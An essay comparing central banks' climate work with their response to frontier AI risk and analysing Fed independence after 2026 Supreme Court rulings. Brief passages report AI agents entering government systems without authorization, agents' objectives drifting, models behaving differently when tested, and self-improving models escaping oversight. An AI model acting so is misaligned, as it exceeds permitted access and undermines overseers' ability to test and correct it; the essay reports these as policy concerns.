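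Ehrmann, Georgarakos and Kenny (2023), in *Credibility Gains from Communicating with the Public*, ran an experiment in September 2021 as part of an ECB survey of more than 10,000 consumers in six countries. They randomly assigned people to five groups. One group read nothing about the ECB's new strategy, and the other four read about its 2 percent inflation target. One of those four also read a statement that climate change is "an existential challenge for the world" which the ECB would take into account in its monetary policy. Another also read an explanation of how the target helps in bad times, and another a promise about housing costs. Everyone then estimated the chance that the ECB would keep prices stable over the next three years.

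People who had read nothing put that chance at 43 percent on average. Reading about the ECB's target raised the estimate by about 2 percentage points. Adding the climate statement made no significant difference, but explaining how the target works raised the estimate by a further 2.7 points.

The experiment is a good test of King's concern because the question was about price stability, and random assignment means the groups should have differed only in what they read. But individual answers varied widely, and with about 2,000 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed an effect smaller than about 2 points. The climate statement also named no specific measures, and an actual decision to favor some companies might do harm even if a vague promise does not.

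Dräger and Nghiem (2023), in *Inflation Literacy, Inflation Expectations, and Trust in the Central Bank*, ran a similar experiment on 4,000 German consumers in March 2022, when inflation was already high. Some read about the ECB's 2 percent inflation target, and others read about both the target and the ECB's commitment to consider the effect of climate change on financial stability. Adding the climate sentence did not raise trust any further. People who had first read a one-minute explanation of inflation moved their inflation forecasts toward the target only if the text also mentioned climate. That group had only about 400 people, and people who had not read the explanation showed no such pattern, so the result may be due to chance.

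A third study, *The ECB's climate activities and public trust* (Eickmeier and Petersen, 2024), seems to give a much more favorable answer. It used a June 2023 Bundesbank survey of 4,151 German households. Respondents were all told that the ECB was monitoring climate risks and supporting the move to a green economy, and then asked how this affected their trust in it.

| Effect on trust in the ECB | Share of households |
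|---|---|
| Strengthens it greatly | 8.3% |
| Strengthens it somewhat | 60.6% |
| Weakens it somewhat | 21.1% |
| Weakens it greatly | 9.4% |

In Eickmeier and Petersen's survey, 69 percent of respondents said the ECB's climate work strengthened their trust in it. But the question had no option for "no change", so people who did not care had to choose a side, and many of them probably chose "strengthens somewhat" as the mildest positive answer. Slightly more people reported a great loss of trust than a great gain. There was also no control group, so Eickmeier and Petersen could not compare people who had heard about the climate work with people who had not.

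The answers also depended heavily on what people already thought. Trust rose most among people who already trusted the ECB and among those most worried about climate change. A statistical model using age, sex, income, education and expected economic growth explained 13 percent of the variation in answers. Adding these two attitudes and prior knowledge of the ECB's climate work raised that to 49 percent. This suggests that many respondents were expressing general opinions about climate and the ECB. Of the people who lost trust, 66 percent feared for the ECB's independence and 57 percent for price stability, or 20 and 17 percent of all households. So a minority of the German public shares King's concerns.

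Many people had not heard of central banks' climate work, so it could not have changed their opinions. In the 2021 survey, more than half of consumers had seen or heard nothing about the ECB in the previous two months, even though it had just announced its new strategy. In 2023, only about 30 percent of the German households knew about its climate work. Any damage to independence is more likely to come through politicians, who do notice this work, than through a general collapse in public trust.

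### Did it slow the response to inflation?

The big central banks raised interest rates late, but their order does not fit King's prediction. The Bank of England, which had a climate instruction from its government, raised rates first, in December 2021. The Fed, which had done the least on climate, waited until March 2022. The ECB followed in July 2022. It began tilting its bond purchases toward greener companies only in October, so its most contested climate measure cannot easily explain the delay. Three central banks are too few to settle the question, especially as their economies differed and Europe depended more on Russian gas.

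King's letter offers better explanations than climate work. A central bank that has promised not to raise rates too soon will find it awkward to raise them when prices start to climb. He also thought that government spending and monetary stimulus were far larger than the economy could absorb, and that central banks were wrong to ignore rapid growth in the money supply. Each of these would have slowed the response or worsened the inflation even if no central banker had ever mentioned climate.

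The Fed also changed its approach to inflation in August 2020. Under flexible average inflation targeting, it would let inflation run moderately above 2 percent for a time after a period below it. It redefined maximum employment as a "broad-based and inclusive goal", which Warsh says people took as a sign that it would accept higher inflation to help certain groups find work. The new approach gave officials a direct reason to wait before raising interest rates. The Fed dropped average inflation targeting in its 2025 review, as the Bretton Woods Committee notes. If Warsh is right about the employment goal, it is a much better example than climate of how reinterpreting a mandate can make an agency worse at its main job.

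Warsh's own explanation of the inflation barely involves climate. He blames officials for assuming that price stability would look after itself, trusting models that did not match reality, and treating money as irrelevant to monetary policy. He attributes the inflation to government spending and money printing, and faults officials for blaming the pandemic and Vladimir Putin instead. He cites no meeting at which the Fed kept rates low for the sake of the climate.

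Climate work may still have distracted officials. Senior central bankers have limited time, and in 2021 they were giving speeches on climate while prices were starting to rise. Warsh asserts that the Fed's wider interests led to errors, but he does not estimate how much time or staff they took up. Convincing evidence would have to come from records of how officials spent their time, or from minutes showing that climate affected a decision on interest rates. Without either, the claim that climate work delayed the fight against inflation is a conjecture, and the timing of the rate rises gives it little support.

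### Appointments and political attacks

The clearest sign of damage is a failed nomination to the Fed's board. One of President Joe Biden's nominees had to withdraw because members of Congress opposed her views on climate, according to Other News' *The climate crisis threatens economic stability*. Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, told a conference in Stockholm in January 2023 that the Fed was not, and would not become, a "climate policymaker". The commentary suggests that the failed nomination influenced him. The episode suggests that climate had become a political liability for the Fed, but senators were objecting to the nominee's own opinions and might have done so even if the Fed had never joined a climate network.

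Warsh has a harder time explaining what happened after the Fed retreated from climate work. It left the climate network in January 2025. If independence were chiefly up to the Fed, political pressure should then have eased, but it grew. By April, President Donald Trump had reportedly discussed firing Powell and installing Warsh in his place, according to *Former Fed governor Warsh says US central bank should change its ways* (Canepa, 2025), published on the day of Warsh's lecture. In August, Trump tried to remove another governor, Lisa Cook. His main complaint was that the Fed kept interest rates too high, which abandoning climate work did not address. Warsh could reply that the Fed had already lost its credibility by then. That would fit his "plot armor" argument but make it very hard to disprove.

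### Duties from lawmakers and duties from interpretation

King had also worried about new work that central banks took on earlier. As outgoing governor, he warned that their efforts to deal with the banking crisis and the recessions that followed risked politicizing them, according to Investment Week's *King warns 'extraordinary' central banks risk independence*. Those earlier duties provide a longer record for judging whether new work weakens central banks.

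Dimitri Demekas, an economist who has advised the Bank of England, compares central banks' climate work with their experience after the 2008 crisis in OMFIF's *2008 is a cautionary tale for climate crisis*, based on a paper with Pierpaolo Grippa. After the crisis, governments gave central banks substantial new responsibilities, above all for financial stability. The governance arrangements for monetary policy did not suit these tasks, because financial stability has no equivalent of the inflation figure against which a monetary policy committee can be judged. This led to friction and, in some countries, a political backlash, followed by a search for new ways to hold central banks to account.

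Demekas expects climate to cause the same trouble. He thinks that lawmakers should update mandates where necessary, but that a clear mandate would not solve the main problem. Moving an economy away from carbon creates winners and losers across society and between generations, so he wants the political process to decide how to do it. If central banks receive climate goals, he wants much stronger political oversight of the banks.

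| New duty | Who decided on it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of England: supervising banks and protecting financial stability | Parliament, after the 2008 crisis | Still in force |
| Fed: closer supervision of the largest financial firms | Congress, in 2010 | Still in force, but the same law narrowed the Fed's emergency lending |
| ECB: supervising large banks | EU lawmakers, after the 2008 crisis | Still in force |
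| Bank of England: supporting net zero | The Treasury, in 2021 | Played down by ministers in 2023; in the 2026 remit |
| ECB: climate work | The ECB, by interpreting the treaties | Continuing |
| Fed: climate work | The Fed, by interpreting its supervisory mandate | Abandoned in 2025 |

The duties that legislatures granted have lasted despite the friction Demekas describes. The Bank of England's climate instructions have changed with the government, and the Fed's climate work ended after a change of president. A duty that rests on interpretation or on a yearly letter is easier to drop. The ECB is an exception, probably because EU climate law supports its reading of the treaties, which no single government can change.

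The two cases differ in more than legal authority. The 2008 crisis had just shown why banks needed closer supervision, while many politicians still dispute how urgent climate change is. Lawmakers also supplied new tools with the new duties after the crisis. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, for example, can require banks to hold more capital when lending grows too fast. Central banks had to pursue climate goals mainly with tools designed for something else, which by Tinbergen's reasoning makes a conflict between goals more likely. The survival of a duty also doesn't show that it made an agency stronger. Demekas argues that even properly authorized work can reduce a central bank's political support.

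### Why the cause is hard to establish

Inflation, hostility to climate policy and political pressure over interest rates all grew in the same few years. Any of them alone could have weakened a central bank. People who pay more for food and rent may trust a central bank less whatever it does about climate. In the German survey, households that expected higher inflation reacted less favorably to the ECB's climate work. That could mean that inflation makes people more critical of everything a central bank does, or that people who doubt the ECB's competence see its climate work as further proof of incompetence.

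Hostility to climate policy also extended beyond central banks. Under an executive order aimed at international environmental agreements, the US Treasury's insurance office, which is not responsible for controlling inflation, left the same network that the Fed had left. The Fed might therefore have faced pressure to leave even if it had kept inflation on target.

Comparing central banks with each other does not show whether climate work weakened them, because those with secure legal protection and a sympathetic government are more likely to choose to do it. The ECB had both, while the Fed was more exposed and did less. If the central banks that did climate work had kept more of their independence, that might be because they had more to start with.

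The split since 2025 offers a better comparison, because the ECB has continued its climate work while the Fed has stopped. Researchers could track trust in each central bank and whether politicians try to limit its powers. But the United States also has a president who has openly tried to influence interest rates and a new Fed chair who criticized the institution before he led it, so any difference between the two banks could have several explanations.

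## Is AI risk more clearly a central bank's business than climate risk was?

Central banks took years to write guidance for banks on climate change, but they reacted to advanced AI within days. In early April 2026 the US company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave about 50 organizations, including the bank JPMorgan Chase, access to the model to look for weaknesses in their own systems.

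Jerome Powell, then the Fed chair, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the heads of the largest US banks to a meeting and warned them about Anthropic's Mythos model. The Fed itself went without Mythos for at least three months, according to *The Fed rang the alarm about Anthropic's Mythos AI* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews. Powell's successor, Kevin Warsh, told a Senate committee on July 15 that he was still trying to get it. "We are not the deciders as to who has access," he said. During that time JPMorgan, which the Fed supervises, could test its systems with the model.

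Canada's banking regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, emailed the technology, security and risk chiefs of banks and insurers on April 29. Regulators rarely name products, but this one named Mythos, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*, and wrote that such models "significantly compress the timeframe for effective risk mitigation". The public learned of the email only in July, after Reuters obtained a partly redacted copy under Canada's access-to-information law. Michelle Bowman of the Fed had complained that officials could use the confidentiality of bank supervision to pursue climate policy out of public view. The same confidentiality covers much of their work on AI, though it is reasonable when the advice might help attackers.

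British officials have said the most in public. In April Andrew Bailey, the Bank of England's governor, said that Anthropic might have "found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open" and that regulators had to understand the danger quickly (Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model*, 2026). Later that week finance ministers and central bankers met in Washington, where Anthropic's Mythos model dominated their discussions, according to The Irish Times' *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026). In May the Bank, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets, jointly told firms how to prepare.

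Bailey also chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. His two previous letters to the G20 governments focused on the Middle East conflict and private credit, according to Central Banking's *Bailey warns AI could crash global financial system*. In August he made AI a main theme. *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (Bailey, 2026) asked authorities to support the safe release of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

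On September 30 he went further in an article on the Bank's website. The trade press reported it under the headline *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026). *Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant* (Ingham, 2026) reports that he wanted rigorous testing before and after a model's deployment to ensure that "intervention is both possible and effective". He thought formal regulation might follow but was the wrong place to start.

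His deputy for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, had asked in June whether markets need a narrower kind of kill switch, one that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown (Breeden 2026, *Agents of change*). She raised this as a research question and did not propose a rule.

In October the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued guidelines on the responsible use of AI that let firms adopt different approaches in proportion to their risks (Central Banking's *Singapore issues guidelines for ‘responsible use’ of AI*, 2026). In November the ECB and the Fed's rate-setting committee both highlighted the risk of an AI bubble (Central Banking's *ECB and FOMC highlight financial stability risks from AI bubble*, 2026). The next day the ECB official Cornelia Holthausen warned that rapid advances in AI posed several risks to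 financial stability (Central Banking's *AI may be going too far, too fast*, 2026).

### How AI could cause a financial crisis

Breeden and Bailey both treat cyberattacks as the most immediate danger. An attacker has to find a flaw in a bank's software, work out how to exploit it, and move through the bank's network without setting off alarms. Frontier models can now do much of this on their own in test environments. Bailey told Parliament's Treasury Committee in his *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* (2026) that Anthropic had used Mythos to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software by May 22.

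Banks can use the same models to find and repair flaws before anyone attacks. But a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw was, so a bank that installs it late may be in more danger than before. Repairs can also cause failures, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024. Bailey warned that many hurried repairs at once could disrupt the financial system even if nobody attacked it.

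An outage at one bank is usually only a nuisance, but an outage at several banks at once, or at a supplier they share, stops people and businesses from paying one another. Banks that were expecting those payments may run short of cash, and customers who fear for their money may try to withdraw it.

In July Bailey also gave reasons for calm. He said that success in a simulation did not prove that a model could reliably attack a well-defended target, that the best models were costly to use at scale, and that developers gave the strongest versions only to trusted partners. He did not expect these limits to last. Ingham notes that by September OpenAI had admitted that its agents had entered Australian government systems without authorization. Breeden said that open models, which anyone can download, may trail the best closed ones by only four to eight months. Counting from April, that would make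 abilities like those of Mythos widely available between August and December 2026.

Dependence on the same few models is another danger. Suppose ten investment funds each use a model that, one time in twenty, misreads a piece of news as a reason to sell. If the models err independently, all ten funds will sell together by mistake about once in ten trillion times, but if the funds share one model that makes the same mistake for all of them, they will do so one time in twenty. Real funds fall somewhere between, because human traders also react to the same news and two firms can give the same model different instructions. The Bank of England is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to learn which features of AI agents make them act as a herd.

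Fast automated trading could make such a herd more damaging. If prices fall, AI agents could sell, push prices down further, and sell again before a person decides whether to step in. Breeden added that an agent's objectives might drift from those its owner gave it. A survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance found that 52 percent of finance firms already use agentic AI, systems that carry out a series of actions on their own (Seers, 2026). In trading, though, firms mostly use it for low-risk tasks such as research, so this danger is still largely a forecast.

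Stock exchanges already have circuit breakers, which pause trading after a large fall. A kill switch would turn off the AI systems themselves, which could do harm if a bank depended on them. According to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), some members of an expert group convened by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority asked whether a kill switch might unintentionally disrupt critical functions.

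Debt-funded investment could cause a crisis even if every AI system worked as intended. AI companies need data centers and chips long before they know how much customers will pay. Large technology companies at first covered most of the cost with cash and shares, but borrowing has risen fast. Dina (2026) reports in *Not everybody always wins* that about $450 billion of AI-related debt was issued in the first nine months of 2026.

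Hedge funds have also borrowed heavily to buy shares. Suppose a fund has $100 million of its own and borrows $300 million to buy $400 million of AI stocks, four times its own money. If the stocks fall by 10 percent, the fund loses $40 million. It now has $60 million of its own and $360 million of stocks, six times as much. To get back to four times, it must sell $120 million of stocks into a falling market. Other funds in the same position also sell, and the banks that lent to them may lose money if prices fall faster than the funds can sell.

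The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (July 2026) describes another way AI could threaten financial stability, through government debt. Investors expect AI to raise economic growth and so help governments carry their debts. If they stopped expecting this, governments might have to pay more to borrow just as share prices were falling. The Bank nonetheless found that British banks were well capitalized, and saw little evidence that AI companies' borrowing was crowding out other borrowers.

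Rapid progress in AI makes cyberattacks worse, while disappointing progress makes the debt harder to repay. A central bank therefore can't treat "AI risk" as a single scenario that varies in speed, as it could with a rising carbon price.

### Climate and AI compared

| | Climate risk | AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the stability goal | Losses reach banks through defaults and falling asset values | Cyberattacks can stop payments directly; AI debt works through defaults and asset prices |
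| Time horizon | Up to 30 years, though a sudden change in policy could bring losses sooner | Months for cyberattacks; uncertain for AI debt |
| Instruments | Mostly tools designed for other purposes | Existing rules for banks' resilience and capital, but no control over AI models |
| Expertise | Weak at first, especially in measuring losses | Strong on banks and markets, weak on frontier models |
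| Winners and losers | Few from stress tests, many from tilted bond purchases | Few from bank resilience, many from limits on AI developers |
| Assigned by a legislature? | No, though the UK government asked for it and EU law can support it | Not as a general task, though existing laws cover much of the work |

Cyberattacks are the clearest reason to consider AI risk more of a central bank's business than climate risk was. In the Bank of England's 2021 climate exercise, banks could absorb their losses. A cyberattack could stop a bank from providing basic services the same day, however much capital it held. Central banks also run their own payment systems, which attackers could target. Even Warsh, who had accused the Fed of straying into climate, asked for frontier models so that the Fed and other institutions could protect themselves. The case is no stronger for AI debt, which threatens banks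 in the same way as climate risk, through borrowers who cannot pay and assets that lose value.

The time horizon is also much shorter for cyber risk than for climate risk. Breeden said that the length of software task the best models could complete was doubling about every seven months in 2019 and about every four in 2024, which means that annual growth rose from roughly threefold to eightfold. She quoted the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, as saying "the timeline is not years, it is months". Bowman's objection to 30-year climate forecasts therefore has little force against cyber risk. But officials may finish writing a rule after the technology has moved on, and Breeden admitted that her list of dangers could look different within a year.

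Supervisors also already had suitable instruments. The Bank of England required firms to keep important services running through "severe but plausible" disruptions, so the joint statement in May could explain what that meant for AI without creating a new regime. The Bank now plans to give more weight in its cyber stress tests to disruption at many firms at once. It is also considering whether firms should be able to rebuild critical systems from nothing (bare-metal recovery). Breeden also mentioned a 2022 Ukrainian program that lets one bank take over another's basic functions.

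Central banks have fewer tools to use against an AI bubble. In July the Bank of England left its adjustable capital requirement, which restrains banks when lending grows too fast, at the neutral 2 percent. Raising it would have made banks safer, but it would also have restrained lending to businesses unconnected with AI and had no direct effect on the funds and foreign investors that buy AI debt. By Tinbergen's reasoning, officials who tried to deflate AI share prices with interest rates would be using one instrument to pursue two targets.

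Central banks know far less about frontier models than about banks. The clearest example is the Fed's three months without Mythos. The Bank of England has built up some technical knowledge, and its *Frontier AI* series includes advice on designing the software that connects a model to cyber defenses and controls what the model can do. But Bailey told Parliament that the Bank draws on the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, and on the National Cyber Security Centre. This is a reasonable division of labor, with the Bank making informed use of other bodies' tests. Those tests have limits, though, because some models behave differently when tested, as Breeden acknowledged.

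Few people other than hackers lose from better cyber defenses, although small banks may find stricter recovery standards harder to afford than large ones. Access to the best models is more contentious. In April, JPMorgan could use one to look for flaws in its systems, while other banks had to wait. If supervisors helped decide who received such models first, they would give some firms an advantage over others.

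Directing credit would raise the objection that critics made to green bond purchases. A supervisor could require more capital for loans to data centers if it had evidence that those loans were riskier. It could not use the same argument to slow AI down, or to favor companies whose models it considered safe. So far, central banks have not used their AI measures for either purpose.

Officials have also promoted the technology. Breeden said that central banks had worked for some years to encourage responsible AI adoption, and that she thought this was in everyone's interest. Encouraging adoption is more like promoting green finance than controlling risk. The Bank can point to its secondary duty to support the government's growth policy. But a supervisor that encourages banks to use AI may later find it awkward to tell them they are using too much of it.

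### Did anyone ask them to do it?

No legislature has given a central bank a general duty to oversee AI. Officials have mostly relied on their existing duty to protect financial stability, as they did when they began their climate work. Unlike with climate, elected politicians have generally asked them to do more on AI.

G7 leaders agreed on June 17, 2026 to ask their finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the risks and opportunities of AI. The British chancellor raised AI risks in the letter that accompanied the Bank's remit that October. The House of Commons Treasury Committee has pressed for faster action. In April it complained that the Treasury would not promise to put the biggest AI and cloud providers under the Critical Third Parties regime during 2026 (Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026). Parliament created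 this regime in 2023 so that financial regulators could oversee technology companies on which the sector depends, and left the Treasury to name those companies. The regime comes close to a legislative mandate for part of the work. In July Bailey expected the Treasury to name the companies within days.

Requests from a committee or a summit carry less authority than a law. They also come from politicians who are currently frightened of the same thing, and a boom in AI shares could change their mood. Central banks got similar support for climate work before politics turned against it.

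Another weakness is that Tucker would delegate a task to an independent agency only where politicians cannot commit to a settled policy. Politicians have no obvious electoral reason to leave banks vulnerable to hackers, so cyber defense does not need an agency insulated from them. The British response fits this, since the Treasury is the lead department for the sector's resilience and signed the joint statement. Central bankers are involved because they know the banks, and their independence adds little.

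The argument for independence is much stronger on AI debt. Governments like rising share prices and the growth from investment, and few would want to risk ending a boom before an election. An official who can warn about a bubble without fear of being fired is useful for the same reason an independent central bank is useful against inflation.

### Where bank supervision ends and AI regulation begins

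Supervision covers what financial firms do with AI. If a bank uses a model to approve loans or move money, its supervisor can ask who is responsible, how the bank tested the model and what will happen if the model fails. This applies whether the bank built the model or bought it. Regulation of AI developers concerns how companies train, test and release models that anyone might use.

| Measure | Who has to act | Is it financial supervision? |
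|---|---|---|
| Recovery standards and cyber stress tests | Banks, insurers and payment systems | Yes |
| Rules for critical suppliers | Technology companies, for services they sell to financial firms | Yes, if the Treasury has named the company |
| Market-wide limits on AI trading | Trading firms and exchanges | Yes, probably led by market regulators |
| Testing of frontier models before release | AI developers | No |
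| A way to shut down a frontier model | AI developers | No |

The rules for suppliers come closest to the limit of a central bank's remit. A model developer could become a critical supplier if enough banks depended on it, and regulators could then ask how it would keep serving them through an outage. They would gain no general power to decide whether its next model was safe to release. Slaughter and May's *New winds blowing* reports an earlier speech in which Breeden suggested that the Bank might have to "think again about the adequacy of the regulatory perimeter" and consider applying some requirements directly to model providers. That would be a significant step, because the same model might also serve hospitals, schools and software companies that the Bank does not supervise.

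In *Growth and regulation*, his annual Mansion House speech to the City of London, Bailey (2026) said that how to ration scarce electricity among uses of AI, and who should be liable when an AI agent exceeds its instructions, were "not questions for the Bank of England to answer". But in the same speech he called for much stronger international coordination of tests on frontier models before they are widely released. Public authorities would test the models first, followed by operators of critical infrastructure.

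This appeal to governments does not take the Bank beyond its mandate. The Bank did not claim the power to carry out the tests, and a bank supervisor can legitimately be concerned about flaws that a model can exploit in a bank. Mark Carney made a similar distinction on climate in 2018.

Part of Bailey's September article is harder to defend on that basis. He argued that cyber threats to payments and banks gave central banks a responsibility to engage with frontier AI, which is a stability argument. But he also warned that models which improve themselves could reduce society's ability to oversee them, and described a "closed loop in which the model progressively governs itself". He may well be right, and a governor who chairs an international watchdog has a platform that few others have. However, nothing in the Bank's mandate or expertise gives its governor special authority on a claim about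 society as a whole. If Lastra is right that a central bank can lose credibility by appearing to overstep, such statements carry some risk even when they commit the Bank to nothing.

Leaving AI risk to other authorities is also risky. According to Seers, Bailey told the G20 that many countries had no system for managing the deployment of advanced models, and that finance's reliance on a handful of technology companies could undermine confidence in the whole market. If no other authority tests a model, a bank supervisor has to deal with whatever the developer releases. That is a good reason for governments to create such an authority, but a poor reason for a central bank to take on the role itself.

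### Could any danger be called a banking risk?

Cochrane objected that central banks had singled out climate from many possible dangers to banks. His objection also applies to AI, though its strength differs between the two.

The mission creep objection is weakest against cyber risk. Supervisors were already working on cyber defenses more than a decade ago, so they did not have to stretch their mandate when AI made attacks faster, cheaper and more widespread. The objection is also weaker because the Bank of England's July report assessed AI alongside the Middle East conflict, government debt and private credit, and considered how these might combine with AI. Still, two of the report's six main sections concern AI, so officials have clearly made it a priority.

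A special exercise on climate made sense because banks' ordinary methods measured the risk badly. The same reasoning applies to shared models and automated trading. A bank can check its own trading system thoroughly without learning what will happen when 50 competitors use a similar one. Studying that requires a view of the whole market, so a financial stability authority is an obvious candidate. The exercise should end, or become routine, once markets and firms can measure the effect themselves.

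AI debt doesn't need special treatment, and supervisors should not build a separate regime for AI loans if they would not do the same for shipping or property. Railways, the early internet and housing all attracted too much borrowed money, and a central bank should watch any debt-fuelled boom for the same reasons. The Financial Stability Board (2026) summary of Bailey's letter lists optimism about AI as one influence on the markets, alongside high valuations, concentration and borrowing.

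The objection is stronger when AI affects banks less directly. If AI put many people out of work, some would stop paying their mortgages, and banks would lose money. By that reasoning, a central bank could claim a say in which jobs companies automate. The G7 leaders' request already mentions labor markets. A central bank can legitimately estimate how many borrowers would default and make sure banks could survive the losses. But deciding how quickly companies may replace workers would create winners and losers on such a scale that Tucker's conditions reserve the decision for elected politicians.

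A workable limit is to consider the remedy as well as the danger, since almost anything can hurt a bank. If the central bank responds by changing what banks, payment systems or financial markets do, it is using powers that lawmakers gave it for that purpose. If it would have to change what AI companies build or whom other businesses employ, it needs a new decision from a legislature. On this test, the Bank of England's recovery standards and Breeden's trading limits belong to financial regulators, but a shutdown requirement for frontier models doesn't, even if it would help banks.

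## Can a US agency oversee AI and stay independent?

The Federal Reserve would need a new law from Congress to have a say in what AI companies build, and two Supreme Court decisions on June 29, 2026 mean that such a law could put its independence at risk. Both cases concerned a president's power to fire the heads of independent agencies. The Court allowed Donald Trump to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission over policy, but kept Lisa Cook, a Fed governor, in her job while she fights her dismissal.

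### How the FTC lost its protection

Congress created the FTC in 1914 and let presidents remove its commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, without alleging any of those faults. He told them that keeping them did not fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued, relying on the 1935 precedent *Humphrey's Executor*.

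That case began when President Franklin Roosevelt fired William Humphrey, a conservative commissioner he did not want at the FTC during the New Deal. Humphrey died during the lawsuit, which continued in order to recover his back pay. The justices ruled unanimously against Roosevelt. They reasoned that the FTC held no executive power because it helped Congress by filling in the details of a law and helped the courts by hearing cases, functions they called "quasi-legislative" and "quasi-judicial". Over the following decades, Congress relied on the ruling to create dozens of similar agencies.

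In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who cannot carry out the laws alone and can answer for subordinates only if he can dismiss them. An agency that enforces a law against private parties exercises executive power, he wrote, "no ifs, ands, or quasis about it". The FTC enforces about 80 statutes, writes binding rules, judges cases in-house and sues companies. In 2025 it won a $2.5 billion judgment against Amazon.

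By that reasoning, a president can fire the head of almost any agency that can order an AI company to do something and punish it for refusing. The majority left a few questions open, including whether the same reasoning applies to Tax Court judges and the Fed.

### Why the Fed kept its protection

Fed governors serve 14-year terms, and a president may remove them only "for cause". In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Governor Lisa Cook, accusing her of naming two homes as her main residence in mortgage papers in 2021, before she joined the Fed. A district judge ordered the Fed to let her stay while she challenged the firing in court.

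In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 not to suspend that order. The majority held that Trump should have explained the evidence to Cook and let her respond before he dismissed her. They did not decide whether the accusation would justify removal, and Trump may try again. But they set a "substantial threshold" for cause, and Brookings expects him to struggle unless important new facts emerge.

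Trump's lawyers had not disputed that the for-cause rule was constitutional, but Justice Clarence Thomas did in his dissent, and the majority settled the question in answering him. Roberts relied on the history of the early national banks. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 and the Second in 1816, and gave both considerable independence. Presidents appointed only 5 of the Second Bank's 25 directors. Alexander Hamilton, the first Treasury secretary, had warned that the mere suspicion of political manipulation would weaken a national bank's credit. His worry resembles the commitment argument economists now make for central bank independence. Roberts concluded that the Fed belongs to the same tradition as the early banks.

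Thomas replied that those banks were corporations with no power to govern anyone. The Fed's board writes rules for banks, and it can fine them $1 million a day and ban individuals from the industry. In *Slaughter* the court had just called such powers executive. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who also dissented, asked, "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" She thought the justices should have waited for a case in which the parties had argued the point.

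The majority's appeal to history doesn't answer this well. Justice Brett Kavanaugh argued more practically in a separate opinion that doubt about the Fed's independence could cause turmoil in the American and world economies. That is a good reason to protect the people who set interest rates, but a weaker one when they do other work.

### What footnote 6 means

The Fed does much more than set monetary policy, and Roberts addressed this in footnote 6 of his opinion. He wrote that the majority upheld the Fed "as currently structured and with its existing enforcement authorities", but did not suggest that Congress could give it "additional regulatory powers that are attenuated from monetary policy".

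A power is attenuated from monetary policy if only a long chain of causes connects the two. The majority left open whether it would accept such powers if Congress granted them, and it did not indicate how long a chain is too long.

Barrett asked whether all the Fed's existing regulatory powers are connected to monetary policy and, if not, whether the others are "grandfathered in", meaning kept only because they came first. For example, the Fed sets debit-card fees by regulation, though they have little to do with inflation. The majority's reference to "existing" authorities suggests that it would let the Fed keep this job. But Roberts did not explain why the Fed should keep a power because of its age when the FTC commissioners lost their protection from removal despite 90 years of practice.

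Bank supervision has a better claim to independence. In his account of the financial panics before 1913, Roberts stressed that the country had no lender of last resort and no way to make small banks lend within their means. But several specialists doubt that supervision needs the same independence as monetary policy. *Reforming the Federal Reserve, Part 7* (Michel and Kedia, 2025) argues that a central bank can run monetary policy without regulating banks, and that doing both creates a conflict of interest. *The Independence of Central Bank Supervision* (Skinner, 2024) argues that independence properly belongs to monetary policy and that the Fed's supervisors have come to share it in practice. The analyst Karen Petrou told American Banker that the research and legislative history behind the Fed's independence do not clearly cover supervision. She thinks rules that can reshape the economy,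 such as those on bank capital, should not be immune from political control.

Critics of the Fed's climate work worried about its credibility and a political reaction. After *Cook*, a task far from monetary policy could also give the Fed's opponents a case in court. If Congress gave the Fed such a power and the Fed used it against a company, the company could argue that officials with that power must answer to the president. The concessions Trump's lawyers made in *Cook* would not bind the company. A private firm, Seila Law, brought the 2020 case in which the Court ended for-cause protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

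If a court agreed with the company, it could strike down the new power, leaving the Fed as it was before, or strike down the governors' protection from removal. In earlier cases about other agencies, the Supreme Court struck down the limit on removal and left the agency's powers intact. Doing the same at the Fed would let a president fire governors over interest rates.

A court could also try to let the president direct the Fed's regulation but not its monetary policy. Trump's Executive Order 14215 seeks this split, as Tarullo (2025) explains in *Can the Federal Reserve Be Split in Two*. Tarullo, a former Fed governor, notes that presidents usually enforce such orders by firing people or threatening to. But the same governors vote on bank rules and interest rates, so a president who fired one over an AI decision would also change the committee that sets rates. The majority cared most about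 monetary policy, so canceling the new power seems the most likely remedy, though the justices have not said which they would choose.

The safest climate duties were those that a legislature had assigned. With AI, however, an ambitious new statute may threaten the Fed's independence more than a modest reading of an old one would, because footnote 6 concerns powers that Congress adds.

### Three hypothetical laws

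| Law | Does it give the Fed a new power? | Link to monetary policy | Likely outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Fed examines how banks use AI | Hardly | Through bank supervision | Survives |
| The Fed examines AI developers that supply banks | Partly | Through banks' dependence on suppliers | Uncertain; better if limited to the services banks buy |
| The Fed licenses frontier models | Yes | Remote | Governors with for-cause protection probably could not run it |

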